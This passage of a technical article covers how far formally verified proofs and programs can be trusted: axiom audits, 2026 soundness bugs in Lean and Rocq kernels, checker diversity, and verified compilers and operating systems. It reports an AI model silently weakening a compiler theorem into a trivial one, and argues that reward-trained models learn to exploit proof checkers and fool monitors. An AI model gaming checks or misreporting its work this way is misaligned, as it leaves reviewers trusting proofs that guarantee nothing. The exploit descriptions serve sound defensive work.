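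Fee solvency has the same weakness as the sorting theorem, because it would hold even if the blockchain accepted no transactions. An internal review found that Monad was cancelling some transactions unnecessarily. The team now says it should also have proved that the check cancels a transaction only if letting it through could leave a later accepted transaction unable to pay. The proof of fee solvency also assumes seven properties of how transactions execute, mostly about their effects on balances. The Rust code that decides which transactions to accept remains unverified.

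## Auditing the axioms, the options and the proof checker

Even if a specification matches what its author wanted and nobody has altered it, the proof can rest on a false assumption, or the proof checker can have a bug. A single command in Rocq or Lean lists a theorem's assumptions. Auditing the checker takes more work, and it became pressing in 2026, when people using AI models found a series of ways to make Rocq and Lean accept a proof of False, the statement that should have no proof.

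### Listing a theorem's assumptions

In Lean, a user enters #print axioms and the name of the theorem. The command also covers everything the theorem depends on, as the Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* explains, so if a proof uses a lemma and the lemma uses an axiom, the axiom appears in the list. For ordinary mathematics the list contains at most three names:

```
propext            two statements that imply each other are equal
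Quot.sound         related elements become equal in a quotient
Classical.choice   picks an element of any type known to have one
```

Excluded middle follows from these three. Any other name needs an explanation. The name sorryAx means that somebody left a gap in a proof using "sorry", a placeholder that proves anything. The editor shows blue check marks next to a theorem once Lean accepts its proof, but the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that they appear even if a lemma used in the proof is incomplete. A project can also store the expected list of axioms and have Lean report an error when the list changes, so that a library update can't add a new axiom unnoticed.

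In Rocq, the command Print Assumptions lists the axioms a proof depends on. These include any unfinished proof that a user ended with the word Admitted, which turns the goal into an axiom. In *How can Coq accept an unsound proof if the kernel is correct?*, a discussion on the Rocq forum, one participant warns that modules can make Print Assumptions unreliable. He recommends coqchk (now rocqchk), a separate program that rechecks the compiled files.

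Neither command lists assumptions stated as hypotheses in the theorem, so an auditor has to read the theorem's statement to find them. For instance, Siek and colleagues' adequacy proof for Scott domains takes de Jong's three principles as hypotheses.

### What Agda's safe mode excludes

Agda's --safe option applies to whole modules. A safe module may import only safe modules, so setting the option on the module with the main theorem covers every module it imports, directly or indirectly. Agda's documentation explains why the option excludes each feature, and in most cases the reason is that the feature can be used to prove a false statement.

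One excluded feature is the pragma TERMINATING, an instruction in the source file that makes Agda trust the user that a function terminates. It makes this definition acceptable, where Empty is the type without elements:

```
{-# TERMINATING #-}
anything : Empty
anything = anything
```

Another pragma turns off the positivity check, which rejected the direct definition of a domain for the untyped λ-calculus. The following proof of a falsehood then goes through:

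```
{-# NO_POSITIVITY_CHECK #-}
data Bad : Set where
  bad : (Bad → Empty) → Bad

self : Bad → Empty
self (bad f) = f (bad f)

wrong : Empty
wrong = self (bad self)
```

Like app(ω, ω) in the λ-calculus, wrong evaluates to itself forever, and the termination check doesn't notice.

The option --type-in-type puts the universe Set inside itself, which allows a version of Russell's paradox about the set of all sets that don't contain themselves. We can represent a set in Agda by a type I of indices and a function that gives the member for each index. Let V be the type of all such representations. Because I can be any type in Set, Agda normally places V in the universe above Set, so V can't be the index type of one of its own elements. With --type-in-type it can, so a set of all sets exists, and Russell's argument produces an element of Empty. Agda's documentation refers to a related paradox,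 due to Girard and simplified by Hurkens, that doesn't need data types.

Agda's safe mode also forbids incomplete pattern matches, which would let a user prove a statement about all numbers by handling only the number 0. It forbids the pragma INJECTIVE, which makes Agda conclude a = b from f(a) = f(b), because that inference is wrong for many functions. It also excludes the option --rewriting, so the PCF and Scheme definitions that use postulated domains fail safe mode because of both their postulates and their rewrite rules.

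Two of the excluded features affect what happens outside the logic. COMPILE allows the compiled program to differ from the definition that Agda checked, and --allow-exec lets a file run system commands during type checking. The second is a risk to anyone who checks a stranger's Agda file, whether or not the theorem is true.

### Axioms that contradict each other

A list of familiar axioms can still be contradictory, because some axioms are consistent alone but not together. For example, K, which states that x = x has only one proof, conflicts with univalence, the principle behind de Jong's foundations. Univalence turns every invertible function from a type A to a type B into a proof that A = B. Using that proof to convert an element of A into an element of B applies the function.

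On the truth values, both the identity function and negation are invertible. So univalence provides two proofs of Bool = Bool, p from the identity and q from negation, and we get

```
true = convert p true      p comes from the identity
     = convert q true      K: p and q are the same proof
     = false               q comes from negation
```

K contradicts univalence, so --safe forbids combining K with Agda's cubical features, which make univalence provable. Lean treats all proofs of the same statement as equal, so K holds there without an axiom, and adding univalence would make Lean inconsistent.

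*Axioms* gives another example, which concerns a function f that works on lists of any type and returns a list of the same type. In many programming languages, such a function can reorder, drop or repeat elements, but it can't inspect them. It therefore makes no difference whether we apply some function g to every element before f or after it:

```
f(map g xs) = map g (f(xs))
```

A user might want to assume the equation f(map g xs) = map g (f xs) as an axiom, since it saves many proofs about list functions. With excluded middle, however, f can be defined to return the empty list if the element type is the type of natural numbers, and the unchanged list otherwise. Let xs be a list with one element that isn't a number, and let g send that element to 42. The left side is then f([42]) = [] and the right side is [42], so the equation fails.

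The Lean Language Reference points out that Lean can't check whether new axioms are consistent. The usual way to show consistency is to construct a model, a mathematical structure in which all the axioms hold. Lean's three standard axioms have one. When a project combines axioms from several libraries, an auditor should look for a published model of the whole combination, because separate models for the parts don't show that the axioms are consistent together.

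### When a proof relies on compiled code

Some proofs consist mostly of computation. A kernel can prove that the numbers from 0 to 1,000 add up to 500,500 by adding them, but kernels compute slowly. Lean's tactic native_decide instead compiles the calculation, runs it on the processor and adds the answer to the proof as an axiom. Since version 4.29, each computation gets its own axiom, which an auditor can read.

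Native evaluation adds Lean's compiler to the trusted base. It also adds every function for which a library supplies a faster replacement, because the compiled program runs the replacement while the kernel uses the original definition. The Lean Language Reference describes native evaluation as generally trustworthy inside certain tactics, such as one for arithmetic on fixed-width machine words, but gives no such assurance for general use. These tactics depend on a fixed, vetted body of code. Other proof checkers can't confirm the result because they don't have the compiler.

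In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits found a Lean function whose logical definition and compiled code disagreed. The function, described in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, extracts part of a string. When the starting position was far beyond the end of the string, the logical definition returned the empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole string. Lean could therefore use the kernel's own evaluation to prove that the extracted part was empty, and native evaluation to prove that it wasn't. The company derived Fermat's Last Theorem from this contradiction in a few lines.

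The editor showed check marks next to the theorem. The kernel had worked correctly, and `#print axioms` listed the additional axiom, so an audit would have caught the false proof. Trail of Bits found the mismatch while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review. It affects every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers fixed it within five days of the report.

In Rocq, the compiled evaluators vm_compute and native_compute belong to the kernel. A proof that uses them needs no extra axiom, so Print Assumptions doesn't show that the proof depends on them. According to a participant in the *How can Coq accept an unsound proof if the kernel is correct?* discussion, most of the related bugs were in Rocq's primitive types, such as built-in machine integers, rather than in the evaluators.

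### What a kernel contains

A small kernel leaves out tactics, notation and automation, but it still has to infer the types of terms, decide whether two expressions compute to the same result, check new data types and generate the rules for recursion over them.

Actual kernels contain more, mainly for speed. Lean's kernel uses GMP, a library for large integers. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) requires GMP 6.3.0 or later because bugs in older versions could make Lean's results unsound. Rocq's kernel includes the two compiled evaluators and a module system, and modules have caused a large share of its bugs.

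The kernel also shares its memory with code that, in theory, nobody has to trust. When a Rocq user leaves out part of a term, a component called the pretyper fills it in. The kernel then checks the completed term, so a mistake by the pretyper should do no harm. But a sufficiently strange term can corrupt the memory they share while the pretyper works on it. Running rocqchk separately gives some protection, since it loads no plugins and starts from the stored files.

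Agda follows the small-kernel design only in part. It translates what the user writes into a simpler core language, but no small component checks the complete result at the end. Separate passes of one large program check types, pattern coverage, termination and positivity, and a mistake in any of them can let Agda accept an invalid proof. The `--double-check` option runs a second type checker over the core terms but doesn't replace the other passes. An Agda proof therefore depends on more code than the same proof would in Rocq or Lean, though the amount of code doesn't determine how many bugs it contains.

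### Proofs of False in 2026

In March 2026, Stérin had Claude Opus 4.6 search for proofs of False for about 72 hours, with hints from experts. It found seven in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel. It also found two in nanoda, a Lean proof checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, and one in lean4lean, the Lean proof checker from the *Lean4Lean* project. The hints for Rocq were fuller, so the counts don't show that Rocq has more bugs than Lean.

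The search in March did not show that Lean's kernel was free of bugs. *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, 2026), posted in January, had already presented a false proof that used a malformed number and got past SafeVerify, a tool for checking submitted Lean proofs. The search missed another bug, which became public in July. VulnCheck's security advisory for it, *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections*, lists every earlier version of Lean 4 as affected.

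Two kernel bugs came to light in July. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean allows opaque definitions, whose values proofs can't unfold, and the kernel didn't check those values for undefined variables. To exploit this, an attacker needs a metaprogram, code that Lean runs in the same process as the kernel while it processes a file. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) notes that a malicious metaprogram already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted.

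The other July bug was more serious. The Collatz conjecture, which remains open, is that every positive integer eventually leads to 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" produced with AI assistance. It contained no "sorry", and Lean's kernel accepted it. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it as issue #14576.

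de Moura's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (2026) explains which check was missing. Lean users can define a data type whose elements contain lists of elements of the same type, such as a tree whose nodes store lists of subtrees. Internally the kernel replaces "list of trees" with an auxiliary type. If the outer type, here "list", has a parameter that none of its constructors mentions, the argument for that parameter disappears in the replacement, and the kernel never checked whether it was well typed. Lean's ordinary front end does check it, so only a metaprogram that hands the definition directly to the kernel could exploit the omission. The developers had a fix ready an hour after the report.

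They were surprised that nanoda had accepted the disproof too. Nanoda did check the argument, but a version only a week old had an unrelated bug and didn't verify the type name in a projection, an expression that extracts one field of a record. Kumar's file put an expression that old nanoda wrongly accepted in the place that Lean's kernel didn't check. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda.

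The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), the notes for the August release, lists five kernel soundness bugs, including the two from July. Three of them can't lead someone to accept an invalid proof if they check it with comparator, a tool that Lean's developers recommend for untrusted proofs. The Collatz bug and one other could, unless the user also ran an external checker such as nanoda. In that other bug, the kernel failed to recognise that some expressions for universe levels can stand for Prop, Lean's universe of statements.

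The September release, 4.34.0, closed three more routes to False. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported all of them, using the company's internal models.

One, #14806, involved the kernel's stored results from earlier comparisons. The kernel's equality test never accepts different things as equal, but it sometimes fails to confirm that equal things are equal. For example, it may confirm a = b and b = c but not a = c. The kernel stored its results in groups of equal expressions, so after the first two comparisons it would accept a = c. The result therefore depended on the order of the comparisons, and a crafted input used this to obtain a recursion rule that didn't match its own type.

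Another, #14807, involved the distinction between proofs and data. Lean treats all proofs of a statement as equal, so it must not let anyone extract data from a proof. Otherwise two equal proofs could yield different numbers. To enforce this, the kernel checks whether a given type is a statement. When it couldn't finish the check, it treated the type as not being a statement instead of rejecting the term, so the prohibition didn't apply.

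The last, #14838, was a memory-management bug rather than a logic error. Lean counts the references to each object so that it can free the memory when none are left. The 32-bit counter can overflow, and on a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could use this to corrupt the kernel's data.

| Bug | What the official kernel got wrong | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| #14576, July | Left some arguments in data type definitions unchecked | Had the check, but an older version accepted the Collatz file through another bug | Same omission |
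| #14806, September | Gave answers about equality that depended on earlier questions | Rejected both known exploits | No result published |
| #14807, September | Took an unfinished answer for "not a statement" | Same error | Probably not affected |
| #14838, September | Relied on a reference counter that could overflow | Not affected, since it doesn't use Lean's runtime | No result published |

The Lean Language Reference stresses that ordinary source code doesn't trigger any of the three September bugs. The bugs are therefore unlikely to affect someone who checks only their own work.

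### Checking a proof again with other software

How much checking a proof needs therefore depends on where it comes from. The Lean Language Reference calls a proof attempt honest if its author wants a valid proof, even if the author and the tactics make mistakes. It calls an attempt malicious if the code goes out of its way to mislead, and it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in this category. This is sensible even if the AI model has no wish to deceive. If its training rewards proofs that Lean accepts, an exploit earns the same reward as a valid proof, and the model may find an exploit that a person would never hit by accident.

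For a proof written in good faith, `#print axioms` is usually enough. The next step is to run `lean4checker`, which rechecks the stored proofs with the kernel. This catches theorems that a metaprogram added without checking them, as well as mistakes in how Lean keeps track of what it has already checked. But the tool doesn't verify the format of the stored files, and it can't help if malicious code took over the computer during the build.

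Comparator is meant for that situation. The person who wants the proof writes the theorem statement in a challenge file and lists the permitted axioms. Comparator builds the submitted solution in a sandbox, which restricts what the code can do to the rest of the computer, and exports the proof as plain data. Outside the sandbox, it checks that the statement matches the challenge and that the proof uses only the permitted axioms. It then replays the proof with Lean's kernel, nanoda or both.

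The result still depends on the sandbox, comparator's own code and the challenge file, and it fails if the same proof can exploit a bug in every checker used. According to the tool's description, as copied in Ecosyste.ms' *Comparator*, nobody had yet independently tested its resistance to malicious input.

Running an additional checker takes little computing time. For mathlib, Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"* lists checking times of 16 minutes for nanoda, 34 for the official kernel and 40 for lean4lean. How much assurance another checker adds depends on how much it differs from those already used. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* says that lean4lean derives directly from the official kernel and isn't really independent, and in the Collatz case it had copied the omission. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* describes a newer checker that began as a copy of nanoda, so it may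 have inherited nanoda's mistakes.

Even a checker written from scratch can repeat the official kernel's mistakes. Nanoda and the official kernel both accepted the false proof behind #14807, although they have separate code bases and are written in different programming languages. This is probably partly because Lean has no complete written definition of its logic. Someone writing a new checker has to consult the official kernel to find out what to accept, and can reproduce a misunderstanding without copying any code.

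After each bug, the Arena, a public collection of tests for Lean checkers, can add the false proof as a test. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-unused-param"*, 15 of 19 entries reject the expression behind the Collatz disproof, one declines the test and another crashes. The two that accept it are an old version of the official kernel and a program that only reads the file. Such tests keep old bugs from coming back, but they can't show whether the next false proof will get past all the checkers.

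Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, is trying a different kind of check with lean-inductive-models, which translates complicated data types into simpler ones and checks the translation. This avoids the complex rules where several of the bugs occurred. The tool rejected both exploits of #14806.

### Verified checkers and Gödel's theorem

One can prove a checker correct instead of adding more checkers. This means proving that whenever the checker accepts a term as a proof of a statement, the term is a proof of that statement under the rules of the logic. Three of the four bugs in the table above were departures from Lean's rules, so such a theorem would have excluded them.

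The MetaRocq project, formerly MetaCoq, defines Rocq's typing rules inside Rocq and proves that a type checker follows them. Its first version, from 2020, didn't cover modules, where many of Rocq's bugs have been. *Lean4Lean* describes similar, unfinished work for Lean. Nested data types, where the Collatz bug occurred, are among the last parts missing from its formal definition of the rules. A checker from a verification project can therefore still have a bug in a part that the proof doesn't yet cover. Lean4lean also runs on Lean's compiler and runtime, so a proof about its source code wouldn't rule out an overflow like #14838.

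Candle, a version of the proof assistant HOL Light, is verified further down, to its machine code. HOL Light has a simpler logic than Rocq or Lean. Kumar, who published the Collatz disproof, co-wrote Candle. A proof checked in another system, HOL4, establishes that every theorem the running program exports is valid in higher-order logic, provided the processor works as the proof assumes. Candle can't read Lean or Rocq proofs, so anyone who wants its guarantee has to carry out the proof in HOL Light's logic.

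None of these projects can prove everything a user might want. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system that contains basic arithmetic and has a checkable notion of proof can't prove its own consistency. If somebody proved in Rocq, without extra assumptions, that a complete checker for Rocq's rules never accepts a proof of False, it would follow that the rules allow no such proof, so Rocq would have proved its own consistency. The theorem allows that only if Rocq is inconsistent, in which case it can prove any statement, true or false.

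MetaRocq therefore takes one property of Rocq's logic as an axiom, that the computation of every well-typed term terminates. Rocq can't prove this property because it implies that the logic is consistent. Gödel's theorem doesn't rule out the rest of the work, since proving that a checker follows given rules doesn't imply that the rules are consistent.

One can also prove consistency in a stronger system. Broekhoff (2025) cites the result that Lean's logic is consistent if set theory with certain very large infinite sets, called inaccessible cardinals, is consistent. Most mathematicians who study these sets expect no contradiction, but proving that would require a still stronger theory. In practice, the risk of a contradiction is small compared with the risk of software bugs. De Moura's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* classes the Collatz bug as an implementation error rather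 than a flaw in Lean's theory, and the September bugs were also implementation errors.

### A bet on human scrutiny

If a false proof gets past every checker, people may still notice. Two formal methods practitioners have bet $256 on whether people would notice quickly. One wins if, within a year, somebody posts an AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator, and at least two experienced Lean programmers examining it in public discussion take 48 hours or more to discover that it is flawed. The flaw may be a bug in Lean or a theorem statement that doesn't mean what it appears to mean.

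The person who expects this has worked in both applied security and formal methods. Companies have a strong incentive to train models on Lean proofs because Lean can score the answers automatically, and he argues that such training keeps producing models that cheat. A model that has learned to get past Lean and the company's monitoring could probably fool human reviewers too. He also cites attacks such as Rowhammer, which changes data by exploiting the physics of memory chips, as a reason not to rely on anyone's list of possible weaknesses.

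His opponent, who writes metaprograms for Lean, also expects more soundness bugs and more cheating models, so the two disagree only about detection. Comparator reduces every submission to a data file of definitions and proof terms that can't run code. Reviewers can load this file into a fresh copy of Lean and inspect it in many ways, and he thinks an exploit will look strange in at least one of them. For example, Lean's front end reports an error when someone writes the malformed definition in the Collatz file as ordinary source code. The code needed to interfere with Lean's internals is also easy to find with a text search.

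The Collatz disproof supports the second view only weakly. People who looked at the file could tell the proof was a cheat, and so could Claude. But Kumar wasn't trying to fool anyone for long, and a claim to have settled a famous open problem attracts suspicion. A false lemma about a program's memory use, deep inside a large verification project, wouldn't attract the same suspicion.

The metaprogrammer worries most about size. Reviewers can spot a short exploit in a short file, but a small exploit is much harder to find in the 100 million lines a model can produce. He concedes that he has paid less attention to misleading definitions and theorem statements, which would count for the other side and which a better kernel wouldn't stop.

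## From the proved program to the running system, and what it costs

Rocq, Lean and Agda check theorems about mathematical functions, but a processor executes bytes. Running a proved program also depends on a translator, a compiler, a runtime library and the processor, and a fault in any of them can make the program behave incorrectly. Developers can assume these components are correct, prove that they are, or prove their theorem directly about the bytes.

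### Extraction and verified erasure

Rocq can translate functions written in its own language, Gallina, into OCaml, Haskell or Scheme, a process called extraction. An ordinary compiler then produces the executable. *Extracting Smart Contracts Tested and Verified in Coq* (2020) points out that this makes the extractor part of the trusted base.

Gallina types can contain proofs, which a running program doesn't need, so the extractor deletes them. Suppose a constant `size` consists of a number and a proof that the number is at most 10. In OCaml, only the number remains. Users can tell the extractor which OCaml value to use for a constant, and *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) warns that they could bind such a constant to 11. The extracted program can then reach a case that the Rocq proof had ruled out.

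Users can replace types as well. Many projects map Rocq's lists and truth values to OCaml's own, which is harmless. But if they map the natural numbers to OCaml's 63-bit integers, an extracted factorial function gives wrong answers from 21! onwards, as the compiled IMP program did.

OCaml's type system also can't express some Gallina types, such as that of a function whose argument must itself work for every type. *Extracting functional programs from Coq, in Coq* (2021) explains that in these cases the extractor inserts `Obj.magic`, which turns off OCaml's type checking for the term. The paper also notes that for a long time the central step of extraction, erasing types and proofs, had only a pen-and-paper correctness proof.

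The MetaRocq project has since proved that step in Coq. Its team had tried to extract their own code, but OCaml's type checker rejected the result until they changed their definitions. *Touring the MetaCoq Project (Invited Paper)* (2021) describes verifying erasure as the obvious next step. The verified procedure turns a Gallina term into an untyped λ-calculus term, replacing every proof with the symbol □. The theorem states that the original and erased terms evaluate to corresponding results. CertiCoq, a compiler for Gallina, uses MetaRocq as its front end and compiles the untyped term to C or WebAssembly.

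### What a verified compiler guarantees

CompCert compiles C to assembly language, and its correctness theorem has this form:

```
if compile(S) = C and S has no undefined behavior,
then every observable behavior of C is an observable behavior of S
```

Observable behavior includes a program's input, its output, and whether it stops. If someone has proved that every behavior of the source program S meets a specification, the theorem extends this guarantee to the compiled program C.

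Both conditions limit the guarantee. A compiler that rejected every program would satisfy the theorem. And if S has undefined behavior, for example by writing past the end of an array, C may do anything.

*Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) gives the corresponding theorem for one pass of CertiCoq. The pass names every intermediate result, so f(g(x)) becomes "let r = g(x) in f(r)". If the source program evaluates to v, the translated program evaluates to some v′ with v ≈ v′. For data such as numbers and lists, ≈ means that the two values have the same structure, but any two functions are related by ≈. Like adequacy for PCF, the theorem is therefore informative only when the whole program returns data.

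It also covers only programs that terminate. To show that a translation preserves infinite loops, one usually gives both programs a step budget and proves this:

```
if the source exhausts a budget of n steps,
then the target exhausts some budget of m steps, with m ≥ n
```

A source program that runs forever exhausts every step budget, so the target program exhausts arbitrarily large budgets and runs forever too. The argument fails for this pass because the translation can reduce the number of steps. In CertiCoq, applying one variable to another counts as three steps in the source and two after translation. CakeML, a verified compiler for a language related to OCaml, avoids such problems by inserting "tick" instructions that only use up budget.

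Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proof for the CertiCoq pass. When it met this obstacle, it silently dropped the condition m ≥ n and chose m = 0. Every program exhausts a budget of zero, so the weakened statement was trivially true and therefore useless. Paraskevopoulou noticed the change only when it was time to prove the top-level theorem.

In 2011, researchers tested C compilers with Csmith, a generator of random C programs. According to kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, they found no bugs in CompCert's verified optimisation passes but did find some in its front end, which was unverified at the time.

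A compiler theorem also has to use the right source semantics, and C has more than one in practice. *Hardening Linux's C Code* (Klaus, 2026) describes an example from the company Runtime Verification, which rewrote in Rust a Linux kernel parser for USB camera data. An out-of-bounds write in the C version had turned up in attacks on phones in 2024. The company ran both versions on the same random inputs and found that they disagreed about a buffer size. The size calculation can overflow a 32-bit signed integer. Standard C leaves the result undefined, but the kernel is built with a compiler flag that makes the number wrap around. The company had compiled the C version without that flag, and the two versions agreed once it was added.

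For some inputs, the C and Rust code computed the same wrong buffer size, which was far too small or even zero. An equivalence proof would have missed this error too. The company also translated the Rust code to Lean and proved that the pass which counts the items never counts fewer than the next pass writes, the property that failed in the 2024 vulnerability. The proof of the full theorem, that the parser never aborts on well-formed input, still lacked four lemmas in August 2026.

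| Route | What the theorem is about | What remains trusted besides the specification and proof checker |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction to OCaml or Haskell | Gallina function | Extractor, the user's replacements, OCaml or Haskell compiler and runtime |
| Verified erasure and CertiCoq | Gallina function | Passes without a proof, and a C or WebAssembly implementation |
| Verified compiler such as CompCert | Source program | Semantics of the source and assembly languages, unverified parts of the compiler, assembler, linker |
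| Lean's own compiler | Lean function | Compiler and runtime |
| Proof about the binary | Bytes in memory | Model of the processor and devices |

In every row, the physical processor still has to behave like its model. CakeML's developers have also connected their compiler to a verified processor design.

### lean-zip: two faults outside the proof

Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a Lean version of the compression library zlib, and proved theorems about it. In *Lean* (2026), the slides of a talk, de Moura presents it as code that AI has proved correct. The main theorem is:

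```
for every byte array data of less than 1 gigabyte and every compression level k,
decompress(compress(data, k)) = ok data
```

Like the earlier compressor theorem, this one doesn't require compress to make files smaller. It also covers decompress only on files that compress produced, so it doesn't cover other files an attacker might send.

In April 2026, a post on kirancodes.me described a test with such files. Claude received the code without its theorems and documentation, so that signs of verification wouldn't lead it to give up. Claude then ran 16 fuzzers, programs that feed mutated inputs to the software under test, for about 19 hours. The fuzzers executed the software 105,823,818 times, while other tools checked for memory errors.

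The campaign found no memory error in lean-zip's own code. This is good evidence for Lean as a programming language, but weaker evidence about the theorem. Lean's type system prevents many memory errors even in code with no theorems, and Claude's assessment of lean-zip credited the type system. A search for memory errors also doesn't test whether decompression recovers the original data.

One of the two faults was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To create an array of n bytes, the runtime allocated 24 + n bytes, including 24 for a header. It computed this sum with 64-bit numbers, which wrap around at 2⁶⁴. For n = 2⁶⁴ − 1, the result was 23, so the runtime reserved a 23-byte block but let the program read up to n bytes into it, overwriting the memory after it. A 156-byte ZIP file that claims to contain 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes of compressed data was enough to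 cause this.

The overflow lies between program text and compiled code on the chain from intention to machine. In Lean's logic, a byte array can have any length and creating one always succeeds, so the wrapped sum could not appear in any theorem about lean-zip. The fault affected every version of Lean at the time. The fix, recorded in The Lean Language Reference's release notes *Lean 4.29.1* (14 April 2026), checks the arithmetic and stops the program with an out-of-memory error if the sum would overflow.

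The other fault was in lean-zip's own code for reading ZIP archives. The code took the size of the compressed data from the file's header and requested that much memory without comparing it with the size of the file. A 156-byte archive whose header listed a size of several exabytes crashed the program, whereas the ordinary unzip tool rejects such a file.

The failure here is between intention and specification, because nobody had stated a theorem about the archive reader. Even a theorem about its results might not have helped, because Lean's logic does not model running out of memory. The specification would need an explicit requirement that the reader never request more bytes than the file contains.

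### A theorem about the bytes of an operating system

M. Frans Kaashoek and Nickolai Zeldovich of MIT verify xv6, a small Unix-like operating system written for teaching, in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026). Their proof does not depend on the compiler being correct. The xv6 kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, which compile to 8,725 RISC-V instructions. AI agents wrote the proof in Rocq. Together, the proof and the generated files it uses have about 1.6 million lines.

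The theorem concerns what a user sees on the console:

```
for every run of the machine model, with the xv6 kernel image in memory
at each boot and the original file system image on the disk at first boot:
if the console input consists of supported commands,
then the console output so far is a legal transcript for that input
```

After `echo hello world`, for example, the only legal output is "hello world" or an error message such as "exec echo failed". If the user types `echo again > f` and switches the machine off and on, `cat f | grep a` must print "again". The theorem allows for eight processor cores, interrupts at any moment and power failures between any two steps. It covers the kernel, the shell and the small programs the shell starts.

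The kernel image in this statement consists of the bytes that the C compiler and linker produced, copied into Rocq as data. If the compiler had translated a line wrongly, these bytes would include the wrong instructions, and the proof would fail. The trusted base therefore doesn't include the compiler, the linker or the semantics of C.

The theorem depends instead on a model of the hardware. RISC-V International, which maintains the instruction set, publishes a formal description of a processor core in a language called Sail, and a Sail tool translates it to Rocq. Kaashoek and Zeldovich added models of the memory, interrupt controller, disk, serial ports and power supply. Readers also have to trust Rocq's kernel, the script that copies the bytes, and the command that lists the axioms (function extensionality and two axioms of the Sail model).

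The theorem's statement depends on 4,627 lines of definitions plus the processor model, which is about 21,000 lines in Rocq, so an auditor can learn what the theorem states without reading the 1.6 million lines.

### Faults in the model

The hardware model also had mistakes. Kaashoek and Zeldovich wrote 77 short test programs, ran them on an emulator (QEMU), a physical RISC-V board and a simulated processor design, and checked whether the model allowed the results. They found 35 discrepancies. For example, their disk model handled requests strictly in order, while QEMU sometimes reordered them. In their original memory model, every core saw all writes immediately, which ruled out some of the results QEMU produced. They changed the models and repaired the proofs.

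Until then, the proofs were valid but applied to a machine more orderly than the one being modelled. The tests can't rule out remaining differences of this kind. The present memory model still forbids some reorderings that the RISC-V standard permits, so the theorem doesn't cover processors that use them.

The proof work also exposed a bug in Sail, the official processor model. When the modelled processor recorded that a program had used a page of memory, it could restore a page-table entry that another core had just deleted. The model's developers agreed that this was a mistake.

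The project found 11 bugs in xv6 itself, ten in the kernel and one in the search program grep. Some are invisible at the level of C. For example, RISC-V processors may keep old copies of instructions in a cache, and xv6 failed to clear it after loading a new program into reused memory. A processor could then execute instructions from the program previously stored there. C doesn't model instruction caches, and QEMU, the only platform on which xv6 had been tested, doesn't show the effect.

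### Why the proof reasons about execution

Kernel code is hard to treat as a function on states, which is how IMP's semantics treats a command. As Kaashoek and Zeldovich explain, functions that return to their callers do not exist at the hardware level. An interrupt can divert the processor after any instruction, and the next instruction depends on the current contents of memory and the page table. Meanwhile, other cores and the disk change the same memory.

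The model is therefore operational, a description of the steps the machine can take. To avoid considering every order of these steps, the proofs use concurrent separation logic, in which a proof about one piece of code must own the memory it touches. The statement count ↦ 5 means that the location count contains 5 and that no one else may access it at present. Take this function, which several cores may call at once:

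```
acquire(lock);  count++;  release(lock)
```

Without the lock, two cores could both read 5 and both write 6. While the lock is free, it owns count. A core that acquires the lock takes ownership of count and must give it back on release. The proof of count++ can therefore treat the code as if it ran alone. A general theorem shows that if every core, device and interrupt handler follows the ownership rules, conclusions proved this way hold under every interleaving.

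Since a processor never finishes, the specifications have no final state. The one for acquire reads roughly as follows, where r is the address to which acquire returns:

```
if    the processor is about to execute acquire
and   it would be safe to continue forever from r while owning count,
then  it is safe to continue forever from here
```

The caller has to prove the middle line. This resembles the continuations in the semantics of Scheme.

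The general theorem is called adequacy here too, although it connects execution with a logic rather than a denotation. It also exposed a bug in the xv6 kernel, where two parts wrote to the same serial port under different locks. Each part had a correct proof on its own, but both proofs required exclusive ownership of the port's output queue, so the adequacy theorem couldn't combine them. In the running system, the two parts could together have overfilled the queue.

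The agents proved acquire correct once and reused the result for every caller. A denotational semantics allows this kind of reuse by composing the meanings of code fragments, but here the logic allows it. The project does use denotational ideas at a higher level, where the specifications of echo, cat and grep are interaction trees. These leave open whether a program reads from the console, a file or another program. One project can't show that a denotational semantics for a multi-core kernel is impossible, but the trace models for threads discussed earlier describe languages far simpler than a RISC-V machine with page tables and disks.

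### What the xv6 theorem leaves open

The theorem restricts what xv6 may print but doesn't require it to print anything, so a system that hangs after power-on would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich rule out this case by running xv6 and seeing output, but they haven't proved liveness, the property that every process keeps making progress.

They also haven't proved non-interference, the property that one process can't learn another's data. The theorem shows that no user program can corrupt the kernel's memory, but it doesn't rule out a program that reads another process's data without changing anything.

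The guarantee about console output stops applying once the user does something unsupported. After `echo xx > /sh`, which overwrites the shell, the specification allows any output, even after a restart. The kernel's own guarantees still hold. If the user runs an unverified program in xv6's sandbox, any output is allowed until the next restart, because the program might print a fake shell prompt.

### How much work the proofs take

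Before AI agents could write proofs, such projects took years. *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (Tu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites 22 person-years for seL4, a verified microkernel, and 6 person-years for CompCert, a verified compiler. CompCert's 100,000 lines of Coq were eight times as long as the compiler.

Work on xv6 took 102 days from the first idea. Even if both researchers had worked every day, the total would be less than one person-year. They paid under $3,000 for Claude subscriptions, and also paid to rent computers. The agents wrote about 1.27 million of the 1.6 million lines, and tools generated the rest. The agents therefore wrote about 190 lines of Rocq for each line of kernel code, although some of those lines concern user programs and RISC-V in general.

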